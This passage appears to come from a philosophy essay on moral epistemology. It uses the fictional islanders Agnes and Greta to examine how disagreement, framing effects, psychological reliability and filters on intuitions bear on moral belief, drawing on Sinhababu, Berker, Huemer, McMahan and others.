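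Suspending judgment might affect Agnes and Greta very differently. Nguyen (2011), in *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, argues that disagreement with people we have reason to respect morally should lead to self-doubt, and self-doubt to restraint. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* discusses a related principle, that it is wrong to do something unless one is justified in believing it permissible. For example, a police officer at a shooting range should not fire unless she is justified in believing that there is no cleaner behind the targets. If Agnes and Greta both suspended judgment about whether killing outsiders is permissible, Greta would have to refrain from it, but nothing would change for Agnes, who had no plans to kill anyone. The principle gives no clear guidance, however, if Greta originally thought killing outsiders was a duty, because suspending judgment would also leave her unsure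 whether she may refrain.

### When the islanders agree with us

Agreement can be a reason for doubt too. Blanchard (2020), in *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, imagines a woman who has read little about crime statistics but believes that refugees commit more crimes than citizens. She then meets a white nationalist who believes the same. If white nationalists are usually wrong about such matters, his agreement is evidence that her belief is false. It may also be evidence that she formed it badly, perhaps from sensational news stories. Blanchard also raises the moral worries that the woman may share the vice that attracts him to the belief, or that she may have missed an implication that makes it appealing to him, such as the support it would give to keeping refugees out.

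Suppose Agnes is 90 per cent confident of her answer to a yes-or-no question about outsiders, and Greta gets only 30 per cent of such questions right. If their errors are independent and Greta agrees with her, Agnes's confidence should fall:

P(Agnes is right | Greta agrees) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

If Greta disagrees, it should rise to about 0.95.

This result depends on there being only two possible answers. Blanchard also discusses someone who gets 95 per cent of simple sums wrong and says that 35 + 15 = 50. He thinks her agreement may be some evidence against the answer, though our own calculation easily outweighs it. But if her mistakes are scattered over many numbers, she is more likely to say 50 when it is right than when it is wrong, so her agreement slightly supports that answer.

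Blanchard also thinks that an unwelcome ally matters only if his faults bear on the belief in question. Osama bin Laden presumably believed that the sky is blue, and this is no reason to doubt it. Agnes also shouldn't worry that Greta keeps promises to her neighbours. But suppose Agnes thinks that her town should house local families before newcomers, and Greta warmly approves. Agnes then has reason to ask whether she reached this view the same way Greta did. Blanchard considers such agreement less troubling than disagreement with a peer, because we expect bad judges to be right occasionally by luck but are more surprised when good judges go wrong.

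Agnes can treat Greta's agreement as evidence against her own view only if she already thinks Greta is unreliable about outsiders, and Greta can think the same of Agnes. The islander who once felt that killing a child would be wrong could take Agnes's agreement as further evidence that her own feeling was only squeamishness. If Agnes and Greta each thought the other less accurate than a coin toss on questions about outsiders, every disagreement on those questions would make both of them more confident.

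## Can non-moral evidence test moral judgment?

Agnes and Greta each distrust the other's judgment about outsiders, but each has checked the other's answers against her own. Sinhababu thinks we can avoid this by studying the psychological process that produces a moral belief. We would find out how often that process produces true beliefs, without assuming that any disputed moral belief is true, and then work out how probable the belief is.

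The first stage is to identify the process that produced a belief, which is hard because the same belief can be assigned to many processes. If a man sees a letter on the mat and believes that he has a letter, his belief came from eyesight, which is very reliable. It also came from "eyesight or wishful thinking", which is much less reliable. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Sinhababu's solution is to group beliefs by the mechanism that causes them, much as chemists group samples of gold by their atomic structure. Because the samples share that structure, someone who has seen a few melt at 1,064 °C can expect the next one to do the same. Eyesight and wishful thinking work so differently that the record of one is no guide to the reliability of the other. A process can also be more reliable in some conditions than in others. Eyesight is good in daylight and poor in moonlight,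 so we can predict that it will be no better on a moonless night.

Sinhababu suggests two ways to measure the truth ratio of the process at the second stage. If the process also produces non-moral beliefs, we can check how many of those are true. If it produces moral beliefs that contradict each other, we know some are false, even if we can't tell which.

The third stage is to adjust our confidence in the belief. Suppose someone learns that the process behind one of her moral beliefs has a truth ratio of 0.1, and she has no other evidence. If she kept the belief, she would have to think both that it is true and that it has a one in ten chance of being true. If she has other evidence, she has to combine it with the truth ratio. Sinhababu imagines drawing a marble from an urn of 99 red marbles and one green one, in light so dim that colour vision is only 90 per cent reliable. In 1,000 draws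 we would expect 10 green marbles, 9 of which would look green, and 990 red ones, 99 of which would also look green. So a marble that looks green has only a 9 in 108 chance of being green, or about 8 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, if Greta is 99 per cent sure that she may kill outsiders, and a process that is right 90 per cent of the time yields the opposite judgment, she can remain about 92 per cent sure. Sinhababu would then ask which process made her 99 per cent sure, and how reliable it is.

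### Counting contradictions

Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no moral question, and 70 say yes and 30 say no. If the right answer is yes, 70 per cent of them are right, and if it is no, 30 per cent are. So we can say that at most 70 per cent are right without taking a view on the question.

One person's answers can also conflict, as Agnes's did when she answered her 20 questions again. Suppose 100 people judge the same case in two wordings, and 20 of them reverse their verdict. At least 20 of the 200 answers are false, so the average truth ratio over the two wordings is at most 90 per cent. The ratio for one of the wordings could still be higher. If everyone judged the first wording correctly, it would be 100 per cent for the first wording and 80 per cent for the second.

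These figures are ceilings on the average truth ratio, so a low one shows that a group is unreliable, but a high one doesn't show that it is reliable. The 80 people who gave the same answer twice may have been wrong twice, in which case the average is only 10 per cent. A hundred islanders who all say, in every wording, that it is permissible to kill outsiders have a ceiling of 100 per cent because they never contradict themselves or one another, but their answer is false every time.

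Sinhababu adds that some moral disagreements should not count against the process that produces moral beliefs. Two doctors who share a moral theory may disagree about whether a treatment is required only because they disagree about whether it is safe. But moral beliefs can also influence factual ones. People have often believed that women or ethnic minorities were mentally inferior because they already felt that these groups deserved worse treatment, and in such cases the moral error can't be blamed on the factual one.

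### Experiments on wording and order

Psychologists have looked for contradictions by presenting the same moral case in different ways. They call it a framing effect when a seemingly irrelevant change in presentation alters people's judgments. In one well-known example, people are more willing to approve of turning a runaway trolley when the question mentions saving the five people ahead than when it mentions killing the one on the side track.

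Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, examines how much such effects matter. One of her examples is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron. Participants read about Nick, who is selling a 1984 Mazda and knows that a third of the cars made that year break down at around 50,000 miles. When a buyer called Kathy asks which year had the defect, he says 1983. Half of the participants read a version in which Nick and Kathy were strangers, then one in which they were acquaintances, then one in which they were friends. The other half read the versions in reverse order. Among those who began with the strangers, 88 per cent rated the lie as worse when Kathy was a friend, compared with 66 per cent of those who began with the friends.

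Demaree-Cotton infers that about 78 per cent of people would have given the same verdict on this comparison if they had read the stories in the other order. She repeated the calculation for every suitable study she knew of. Across the statistically significant effects, an average of about 80 per cent of people would have given the same verdict either way, with individual results between 60 and 96 per cent. She is responding to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to justify beliefs without independent confirmation. She is inclined to think that 80 per cent reliability is enough for some initial justification.

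But 80 per cent measures how stable people's verdicts are, not how many are true. If 20 per cent of people reverse their verdict, the average share of true verdicts could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. Demaree-Cotton's method may also miss some reversals. If 30 people in a hundred would switch from yes to no and 8 from no to yes, the totals change by only 22. For reasons like this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, object to relying only on experiments in which each person sees one version. They tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people both versions, and think the results strengthen the evidence from framing.

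Demaree-Cotton's figures give us a better upper limit on the average truth ratio, even if we don't know who would have changed their answers if the order had been different. If it is worse to lie to a friend, then 88 per cent of Haidt and Baron's participants were right in one order and 66 per cent in the other, an average of 77. If it isn't, the figures are 12 and 34 per cent, an average of 23. So the average truth ratio is at most 77 per cent. The table applies this calculation to five of the judgments she lists. The second and third rows come from one trolley study, and the last two from another.

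| Judgment | Agreed in one order | Agreed in the other | Highest possible average truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the car is worse if the buyer is a friend | 88% | 66% | 77% |
| It is acceptable to turn the trolley | 94% | 78% | 86% |
| It is acceptable to push a man in front of the trolley | 46% | 48% | 53% |
| Karl should not turn the trolley | 32% | 68% | 50% |
| Karl should not push the man | 76% | 80% | 78% |

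In the fourth row, people did exactly as well as Killoren's coin, whichever answer is correct. That study had only 25 people in each order, so it may exaggerate the effect of order. Stable verdicts can still be unreliable, as the third row shows. Order made hardly any difference to the verdicts on pushing the man, but people were almost evenly divided, so nearly half of them were wrong in either order.

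Most of these cases are strange and difficult, and Demaree-Cotton expects ordinary moral judgments to be steadier. Outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong opinions. Hardly anyone would change her mind about whether torturing a child is wrong because she read some stories in a different order. This is plausible, but Greta has strong opinions about outsiders, so we should expect her verdicts about them to be just as steady.

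### Are philosophers steadier?

If training protected people from these effects, we could reasonably give more weight to the judgments of trained people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether it does by giving moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order effects were similar in size in all three groups. One pair of cases, involving a life vest, contrasted an active harm with a failure to help. According to Demaree-Cotton's table, 38 per cent of respondents with doctorates in ethics judged the act and the omission morally equal when the act came first, but only 17 per cent did when the omission came first. For people outside universities, the figures were 44 and 33 per cent.

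Order also affected the principles that philosophers accepted afterwards. After the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62 per cent agreed if they had seen the side-effect cases first, compared with 46 per cent if they had seen the other cases first. This matters for reflective equilibrium because Agnes also formed her principle after considering cases in a certain order. If she had begun with the man with the knife, she might never have adopted the principle that lying is always wrong, and she might have ended with a different view.

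Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, later tried to eliminate the effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two trolley cases, in random order, on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Each then chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people, and the choice is between a programme that will save 200 and one that has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same outcomes described by how many people would die.

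Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The delay did not reduce the effects of wording or order. Philosophers and participants who said they were experts on these problems, or had held a stable opinion about them beforehand, were as susceptible as the other academics. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies confirmed the finding about philosophers.

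In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021), McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, in which the wording stressed either the good or the bad side of the same outcome. When different people read the different wordings, their average ratings differed by 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A difference of 0.22 means that if we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had read the favourable wording would give the more favourable verdict about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

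Some reported effects on moral judgment may not exist. Earlier research suggested that people make more extreme judgments when the text has a black-and-white border or background. New experiments in *"Black-and-White" thinking* (2025) used the dilemma of Heinz, who steals a drug to save his dying wife, and consistently failed to find the effect.

So framing seems to have a fairly small effect on most moral judgments. But Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that a frame can also change how strong an intuition is without reversing it. This could be a bigger problem than the percentages suggest, because Agnes resolved every conflict in favour of the belief she was more confident in, and the wording of a case could change which belief that was.

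McDonald and colleagues say that psychology can show that a process of moral judgment is unreliable but not that it is reliable. That is true of all the experiments so far, since they only look for contradictions. To show that a moral process was reliable, Sinhababu would have to use its record on non-moral questions instead of looking for contradictions. The best-known attempt to discredit some moral judgments by studying how the mind produces them did not rely on contradictions either.

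### Greene and Singer on the footbridge

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues tried to explain why most people accept turning the trolley but condemn pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. They scanned the brains of people considering such cases and concluded that two processes compete. An emotional process produces deontological judgments, on which certain ways of treating people are wrong even when the result would be better overall. A more deliberate process produces consequentialist judgments, on which the right act is the one with the best result. Greene and Peter Singer argue that if this is right, we should distrust our deontological intuitions, including the one about the footbridge.

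The psychology is itself in dispute. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) examines Greene's finding that people took longer to approve of harming someone "up close and personal" than to disapprove of it, as if they had to overcome an emotion first. Much of the difference came from cases that were hardly dilemmas and that nearly everyone rejected immediately, such as one in which a man arranges an attack on his wife so that she will appreciate him when he comforts her. When Greene's group left such cases out, the difference disappeared.

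More recent evidence gives Greene's theory only weak support. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues (2025) combined 731 effects from 139 studies and found that people who judged intuitively were slightly more likely to give the deontological answer. The odds ratio was 1.18, which would raise the share giving that answer from 50% to 54%. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Greene's theory might have led one to expect the reverse.

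Berker's main objection would stand even if Greene were right about the psychology. He first dismisses the idea that we should distrust a judgment merely because emotion produced it, since many philosophers have thought that emotions help us to recognise what matters. He then turns to what he considers Greene and Singer's best argument:

1. The emotional process responds to whether a harm is up close and personal.
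2. Whether a harm is up close and personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So the emotional process responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So we should not trust the deontological intuitions that it produces.

Step 2 is a moral premise, as Greene and Singer admit. Berker argues that once we have this premise, the brain scans add nothing to the argument. The argument is just as good without the word "emotional", because the case against the intuitions rests on the feature they respond to, not on the part of the brain that produces them.

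He also doubts step 1. In a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can save them by pushing the turntable, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, although the harm is about as close and personal as in pushing the stranger. If closeness doesn't separate the cases we condemn from those we accept, we need to find out what does, and that feature may matter morally. A deontologist can also reverse the argument and say that the deliberate process leaves out something relevant, such as the fact that the person who dies is not the one who benefits.

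Kumar and May (2019) think in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* that most sweeping arguments of this kind face a similar dilemma. Either the suspicious factor isn't a main basis for the beliefs, or it is, but relying on it doesn't make them unjustified.

Experiments can still help, since people often don't know what they are responding to. If Agnes learned that a defendant's attractiveness affected her verdicts, she would have reason to revise them. But she would be relying on the belief that attractiveness is irrelevant to guilt. Greta could argue against her in the same way. If experiments showed that Agnes's sympathy responds to suffering regardless of the sufferer's ancestry, Greta would conclude that Agnes's sympathy is unreliable, because Greta thinks the suffering of outsiders is morally irrelevant.

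### Does Sinhababu need a moral premise too?

Sinhababu intends his method to avoid Berker's objection, and it largely does when he counts contradictions. If someone approves of an act under one description and condemns the same act under another, it follows logically that one of her verdicts is false, and Greta would agree.

Some framing experiments may not compare verdicts on the same act. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked people about a man who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Some versions called the man Jim, and others called him "you". According to Demaree-Cotton's table, 53 per cent of non-philosophers thought that Jim was obliged to shoot, but only 19 per cent thought that they themselves would be. Among philosophers, the figures were 9 per cent for Jim and 36 per cent for themselves. These answers are inconsistent only if it makes no moral difference who shoots.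 Demaree-Cotton doubts that, and suggests that people may reasonably consider what they know about their own motives and abilities. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* makes the broader point that calling a factor irrelevant is part of a moral theory, though some factors are irrelevant on nearly any theory.

The results that need no moral premise do little to support Greene and Singer. In one of the trolley studies in the table, the ceiling was 86 per cent for turning the trolley and 53 per cent for pushing the man, but in the other the figures were 50 and 78 per cent. We can't tell from contradictions alone which of the two intuitions to trust.

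They don't settle the dispute between Agnes and Greta either. Sinhababu says that we should count beliefs from every culture in history, so the islanders can't avoid the problem merely by agreeing among themselves. He points out that people have believed genocide permissible, or even obligatory, from biblical times to the age of colonial empires and beyond. Suppose that Agnes and Greta formed their beliefs about killing outsiders by the same process, absorbing moral feelings from those around them. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who have used this process agree with Agnes and 40 per cent with Greta. The truth ratio of the process on this question is then either 0.6 or 0.4. But we can't give each woman's belief a probability of 0.6, because the killings would then be 60 per cent likely to be wrong and 60 per cent likely to be permissible. If we have to treat the two beliefs alike,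 each gets 0.5, and Agnes loses as much confidence as Greta does.

The doubt would also extend to questions on which they agree. Sinhababu argues that if one process produces all religious beliefs, and religions contradict one another so often that the process must be unreliable, believers should also doubt doctrines that no other religion explicitly denies. Similarly, if the process that produced Agnes's views about outsiders also produced her belief that the car dealer was wrong to lie, she should become less confident of that belief, even though Greta shares it.

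We might instead treat an islander's upbringing and Agnes's upbringing as different conditions, like daylight and moonlight. Sinhababu wants to divide processes in whatever way best predicts which beliefs are true, and people with different upbringings may well differ in how often they are right. But then the islanders no longer contradict anyone who shares their conditions, so the upper limit on their reliability returns to 100 per cent. To discover that their upbringing makes them less reliable than Agnes, we would need to know whether some of the moral beliefs in question are true. The argument therefore depends on whether we can find that out using Sinhababu's other measure.

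### From non-moral questions to moral ones

Berker considers an argument that emotional processes are quick and rough on other subjects, so they are probably quick and rough on moral ones. He replies that this begs the question, because we can call a process a rough shortcut to the right answer only if we have some idea of what the right answers are, and in ethics people dispute those answers.

Sinhababu thinks this sets the standard too high. He imagines a man called Ed, who admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sport, investments and love. Ed has paid to have his head frozen after death because he expects a future society to revive him. When his friends call this wishful thinking too, he answers that wishful thinking has never yet been wrong about frozen heads. Similarly, someone might have told Galileo that the telescope's reliability for ships and lighthouses was no evidence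 of its reliability for the moons of Jupiter. But in 1676 the Danish astronomer Ole Rømer used a telescope to time an eclipse of one of those moons, and obtained a speed of light within 30 per cent of the true value, centuries before a spacecraft could check what telescopes showed.

Both replies are obviously bad, so a record can sometimes carry over to a new subject. It carries over in these cases because whatever explains the record is also present in the new case. A telescope gathers light from a moon the same way it does from a ship, and Ed's hopes have no more influence on future medicine than on football. Sinhababu himself mentions a case where this kind of inference may fail. Some psychologists think the process we use to detect other people also makes us believe in gods. If they are right and there are no gods, the process has an excellent record on people but a terrible one on gods.

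Sinhababu uses large numbers to illustrate how unreliability in non-moral judgment can carry over to moral judgment. People asked to place a million on a line from a thousand to a billion often put it halfway, when it belongs almost at the thousand. In another study, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill. The median answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Sinhababu suggests that the same insensitivity to large numbers explains both results, and that we should distrust moral judgments that depend on it.

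This is a fairly convincing reason for doubt. If Agnes can't tell how much bigger one number is than another, she is unlikely to judge correctly how much worse one disaster is, unless the numbers make no moral difference. But she can't learn from it how much worse the bigger disaster is. It also gives Greta no reason to doubt her view of outsiders, which doesn't depend on how many there are.

The example that could matter to Greta is introspection, which has a good record. People use it to form beliefs about their own experiences, such as that a sound is loud or a colour bright, and these beliefs are very reliable in normal conditions. Some philosophers think that introspection also tells us that pleasure is good and pain is bad. If it does, Sinhababu argues, we should expect it to be as reliable about goodness as it is about loudness. He also hypothesizes that all our other basic moral beliefs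 come from an emotional process that contradictions show to be unreliable. If both claims were true, we would be left with hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Sinhababu offers this as an illustration and says that the psychology needs further evidence.

If goodness belongs to pleasure as loudness belongs to a sound, then an outsider's pleasure is as good as Greta's, and she is wrong to think that it counts for nothing. But introspection may be reliable about loudness because loudness is a feature of the experience itself, and we need to know whether goodness is too. Greta could say that she learns from introspection only that her pleasure is pleasant and that she wants it to continue. Concluding that it is good would then take a further judgment, and the reliability of introspection about sounds and colours is no evidence that this judgment is reliable.

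She could also grant that introspection shows her that her own pleasure is good, but deny that it shows her anything about other people's pleasure. Agnes would reply that her pleasure and theirs are alike in every way that matters. A psychologist might be able to confirm that they feel the same, but could not confirm that how they feel is what matters.

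## Which judgments should we trust after reflection?

Agnes and Greta might make progress by asking which of their moral judgments deserve the most trust. Philosophers have proposed several rules, or filters, for choosing them. A good filter would pick out judgments that are more likely than others to be true. If Greta's views about outsiders failed a filter she had reason to accept, Agnes could criticise them without first assuming they were false.

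### Calm, informed and disinterested

Rawls's conditions on considered judgments are a filter of this kind. In *A Theory of Justice* he sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The reason for this applies to judgment in general. Frightened people also make mistakes in arithmetic, and if that is because fear makes it hard to concentrate, fear will probably affect their moral judgments too.

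Greta easily meets the conditions. She is calm, she knows the facts, and she has nothing to gain because no outsiders live on the island. A man she proposed to kill might not meet them, since he would be frightened and would have a lot to gain from concluding that killing him was wrong. If we applied the conditions strictly, we would count Greta's verdict and ignore his.

A Harvard handout, *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), points out that none of Rawls's conditions excludes a judgment because of its source. In 1951 he did require that the judge not consciously apply a principle, as far as introspection could tell, but he later dropped this requirement. It would hardly have excluded Greta's verdicts about outsiders, because her upbringing has made them feel immediate.

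The philosopher Stephen Butterfill proposes a stricter filter in lecture slides on moral psychology. He argues that fast mental processes are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and that philosophers rely on these processes when they accept a moral claim without inferring it from anything. So if trolley cases and disputed principles involve unfamiliar situations, we can't use our intuitions about either as premises when seeking knowledge. This seems to count against Greta's judgment, since she grew up without meeting any outsiders, but she can reply that after a year of defending it, the judgment no longer comes from a fast process.

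The slides also quote the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who advises trusting intuition when it rests on representative experience and "much valid feedback". A nurse who guesses which patients will get worse soon finds out whether she was right. An island child who pities an outsider in a story gets feedback from her teachers, but we would have to make a moral judgment to decide whether that feedback was valid.

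### Confidence

When two of her beliefs conflicted, Agnes usually kept the one she was more confident in. That is sensible for a carpenter judging lengths by eye, because she has often measured them afterwards and knows how reliable her confidence is. Agnes has never been able to check her moral judgments in this way.

In *Can Intuitions Justify Moral Claims?*, Jaggar and Tobin (2024) argue that moral confidence partly reflects social position. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who says in a work on Britain's abolition of slavery that the more power people have, the more prone they are to confuse what they want with what is right. They also quote John Maynard Keynes's description of the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who met contrary intuitions by gasping and shaking his head until his hair shook. Anderson notes that Moore's intuitions about what is good differed from those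 of many people who valued justice, freedom and meaningful work. She thinks this was because he consulted only a small circle of friends.

Strong feelings may even be a reason for distrust. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) sets out a sceptic's comparison with juries. Courts exclude a defendant's friends and enemies, and excuse a rape victim from the jury in a rape trial, because strong feelings might distort these people's judgment. Strong feelings often accompany confidence, though the two are different. Greta might like a filter that removes strongly felt judgments, since Agnes is horrified by killing outsiders and Greta is not.

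### Cases or principles

In a 1974 paper quoted in McMahan's *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics*, Singer suggests we assume that our intuitive verdicts about particular cases probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that groups once needed to survive. On that assumption, Singer says, "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments". We would have to start from general principles instead.

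Huemer gives more detailed, non-moral reasons for preferring abstract principles. People have stronger feelings about killing a disabled infant than about the principle that a being has a right to something only if it can desire that thing. Natural selection may have shaped our attitudes to incest and children, but our ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning that it could have shaped. Cultures teach people whom they may marry and how to greet a stranger, but they usually teach no clear view of Kant's categorical imperative.

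Abstract principles have a different weakness. People tend to accept them after considering only typical cases. Huemer gives the example of the principle that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. This seems obvious, but it fails when two assassins, Lefty and Righty, shoot at the same informer. Lefty's bullet arrives first and kills him, but Righty's would have killed him if Lefty had not fired. Agnes's principle that lying is always wrong failed for a similar reason. Huemer thinks principles of middling generality, such as "adultery is wrong", have both weaknesses, since they are specific enough to attract bias and general enough to have exceptions that people overlook.

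Singer's filter would have done harm on the island. The islander who felt that killing a child would be wrong had a true intuition about a case and a false principle, and she gave up the intuition. Huemer's point about culture does not help her either, because her culture did teach her the abstract principle that ancestry determines who counts.

McMahan thinks we should start with particular cases, because nobody should be confident of a substantive moral principle before finding out what it requires in them. He also thinks that principles ultimately justify our verdicts about cases, because a sound verdict expresses some deeper value. But he thinks we have to discover those values by looking for the principles that best explain our verdicts, much as linguists work out grammatical rules that speakers follow without being able to state them.

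McMahan's evidence for trusting judgments about cases comes from teaching. Nearly all his students, many of whom grew up in distant parts of the world, think that it is permissible to turn a trolley away from five people and towards one, but that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. They usually can't say what makes the difference, and they have probably never thought about such choices before, so McMahan doubts that they learned these answers. He also finds that people disagree more as the discussion moves from cases to principles.

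McMahan admits that his evidence of agreement among students is anecdotal. If their agreement comes from an inherited disposition, we still need a reason to think the disposition leads to true verdicts. He says that we can question what biology inclines us to think. He believes natural selection would have left us with little concern for animals, yet many people who have reflected carefully on our treatment of them have concluded that it is indefensible.

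Alice Baderin also prefers judgments about cases. In *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, she recommends taking them from public opinion, because philosophers' verdicts are more likely to be tainted by commitment to principles. But on the island the public's verdicts are tainted too, because everyone learned the principle about ancestry in childhood. Starting from cases might have helped the islander who felt sorry for the child, but it would not help Greta, whose verdicts about cases are as bad as her principle.

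### Formal constraints

Huemer most trusts what he calls formal principles, which do not say that anything in particular is good or bad. One is that "better than" is transitive, so if a holiday is better than a day's work, and the work is better than a toothache, the holiday is better than the toothache. Another is that two things exactly alike in all non-evaluative respects are morally alike. Emotion, culture and self-interest would not obviously bias us towards such principles. Huemer also thinks we can see why they must be true. When someone offers a counterexample to one of them, we call it a paradox, whereas when we hear about Lefty and Righty, we simply give up the claim about causes.

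Greta satisfies both constraints. Her ranking could be transitive even if it put the slightest convenience of any islander above the life of any outsider. She also treats like cases alike, because islanders and outsiders differ in ancestry, which is a non-evaluative difference.

Formal constraints can still create trouble for some moral views. Many people think it can be wrong to harm one person even if someone else would benefit slightly more. Huemer imagines two actions of this kind, which affect only two people:

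| Action | Effect on Ivan | Effect on Joan |
|---|---|---|
| First action | −1 | +2 |
| Second action | +2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

If each action is wrong because of the harm it does, it seems to follow that doing both is wrong, yet doing both leaves Ivan and Joan better off. Huemer suggests that we might have to give up the ban on such harms. He offers this only as an illustration and notes that a defender of the ban could instead reject the constraint, or say that the second action is not a forbidden harm if someone also performs the first.

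The constraint is open to question. Suppose each of two drugs would poison a patient on its own, but together they would cure him. It would be wrong to give him either one alone and right to give him both. Huemer also states a more careful version, which the drug example does not contradict: if it is wrong to do A, and wrong to do B given that one does A, then it is wrong to do both. But to apply this version to Ivan and Joan, we have to make a moral judgment about whether it is still wrong to take 1 from Joan when she has just gained 2.

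### Signs of bias

Huemer also screens intuitions for bias. He distrusts those that are specific to one culture, favour its practices over those of others, encourage behaviour favoured by natural selection, or serve the interests of the person who has them. He then looks for a large body of intuitions that fit together.

Huemer argues that fit can help even if most intuitions are false. If a detective questions six witnesses separately, and two report the same number plate while the other four each report a different one, the two who agree are probably right. But this works only if the false reports differ from one another, and the islanders' false intuitions about outsiders all agree.

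The rule against intuitions that favour oneself is a bigger problem for Greta, because her principle favours her own people. She could reply that her people really do matter more, so her intuition is accurate and not biased. Agnes can answer without a moral premise. Suppose the people on each of ten islands believe that only those who share their ancestry matter. At most one of the ten beliefs is true. Greta should therefore be much less confident of her belief unless she has some reason, besides how obvious it seems to her, to think her island is the exception. If the people on all ten islands believed that everyone matters equally, their beliefs would not conflict.

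This is a real difference between Agnes and Greta, and Greta could recognise it. It does not show that Agnes is right, because ten islands could agree and all be wrong. Greta could also deny that her belief came from the same process as the others. She would then need to show that her island forms beliefs differently, in a way that affects how often they are true.

The rule may also lead us to distrust true judgments. When an enslaved man judges that slavery is wrong, his judgment favours him.

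### People who have suffered from a practice

Jaggar and Tobin would sometimes give such a person's intuitions extra weight. They say white abolitionists could recognise slavery's physical cruelty, but that it took black abolitionists to bring out how it deprived people of autonomy, dignity and honour. They also cite Susan Brison, who criticised privileged male philosophers for imagining rape as normal sex without consent, a description that rape survivors find false and insulting. Philosophical training does not make up for such blind spots. Hastings Rashdall, a distinguished Oxford utilitarian, wrote that the well-being of countless Chinese and black people must give way to a higher life for far fewer white men.

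This doesn't necessarily conflict with excusing a rape victim from a jury. The jury has to decide whether a particular man is guilty, whereas Brison was discussing what rape is like and why it is wrong. But the views do conflict over slavery. The enslaved man has a personal stake and presumably strong feelings, so Rawls's conditions and Huemer's rules count against his judgment, while Jaggar and Tobin give it extra credence.

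Part of their case needs no moral premise, because people who have been enslaved know things about slavery that others do not. But slave-owners had first-hand experience of slavery too. If Anderson is right about power, we have a reason to discount the owner's judgment about whether slavery is wrong, but we need a further reason to accept the enslaved man's.

Jaggar and Tobin say that intuitions can serve as evidence only after people have selected and refined them by "just methods", which give everyone involved a fair hearing. They argue that such methods bring in more ideas and more informed criticism, which makes moral claims more reliable, as it does scientific ones. In an earlier article, *Situating Moral Justification*, they criticise discourse ethics, which tries to justify moral norms through discussion among the people they affect. Jaggar and Tobin argue that in unequal societies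 such discussion can rationalise the claims of the powerful.

The islanders could discuss outsiders for years on equal terms with one another. Jaggar and Tobin would object that the islanders had left out the people their conclusions would affect most. Greta would answer that the islanders' method was already just, because outsiders have no claim to a hearing. This filter excludes her judgments, but only because it relies on a moral premise she rejects.

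### A standard for starting points

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Kelly and McGrath argue that reflective equilibrium also needs a standard for which starting beliefs are reasonable. Someone might follow the method perfectly and still end up with unreasonable beliefs because she began with unreasonable ones. Applying the method more carefully would not help her, since she made no mistake in applying it.

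Baumberger and Brun, like Szutta, require some of a person's commitments to be credible independently of their coherence. Agnes and Greta could both accept this and still disagree about which of their commitments qualify.

It is hard to make the standard more specific without answering moral questions. Requiring starting judgments to be calm, informed, confident and stable would not exclude the belief in a duty to kill at random in Kelly and McGrath's example. Nor would excluding judgments that show signs of bias, since such a duty flatters nobody and would hardly have helped anyone's ancestors to survive. The belief fails Huemer's rules mainly because so few people hold it. A rule against unpopular judgments would also have excluded the judgments of the first people to oppose slavery in a society where everyone else accepted it.

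Williamson's view that only knowledge fully justifies a belief suggests another standard, that people should begin from what they know. The standard doesn't refer to morality, and it excludes every false starting point. But Agnes and Greta would have to decide whether Greta's principle about ancestry is true before they could use the standard to decide whether she may begin from it.

We could say that it is unreasonable to begin from the belief that one should kill at random, or that some people's pain does not matter. These exclusions are plausible and easy to apply, but they involve moral judgments. Kelly and McGrath's argument doesn't rule them out, since it shows only that the method needs a standard, and that standard may have moral content. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have to rely on human judgment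 somewhere. If that is right, we should expect Greta to reject the standards that most directly exclude her principle.

### Two filters on the footbridge

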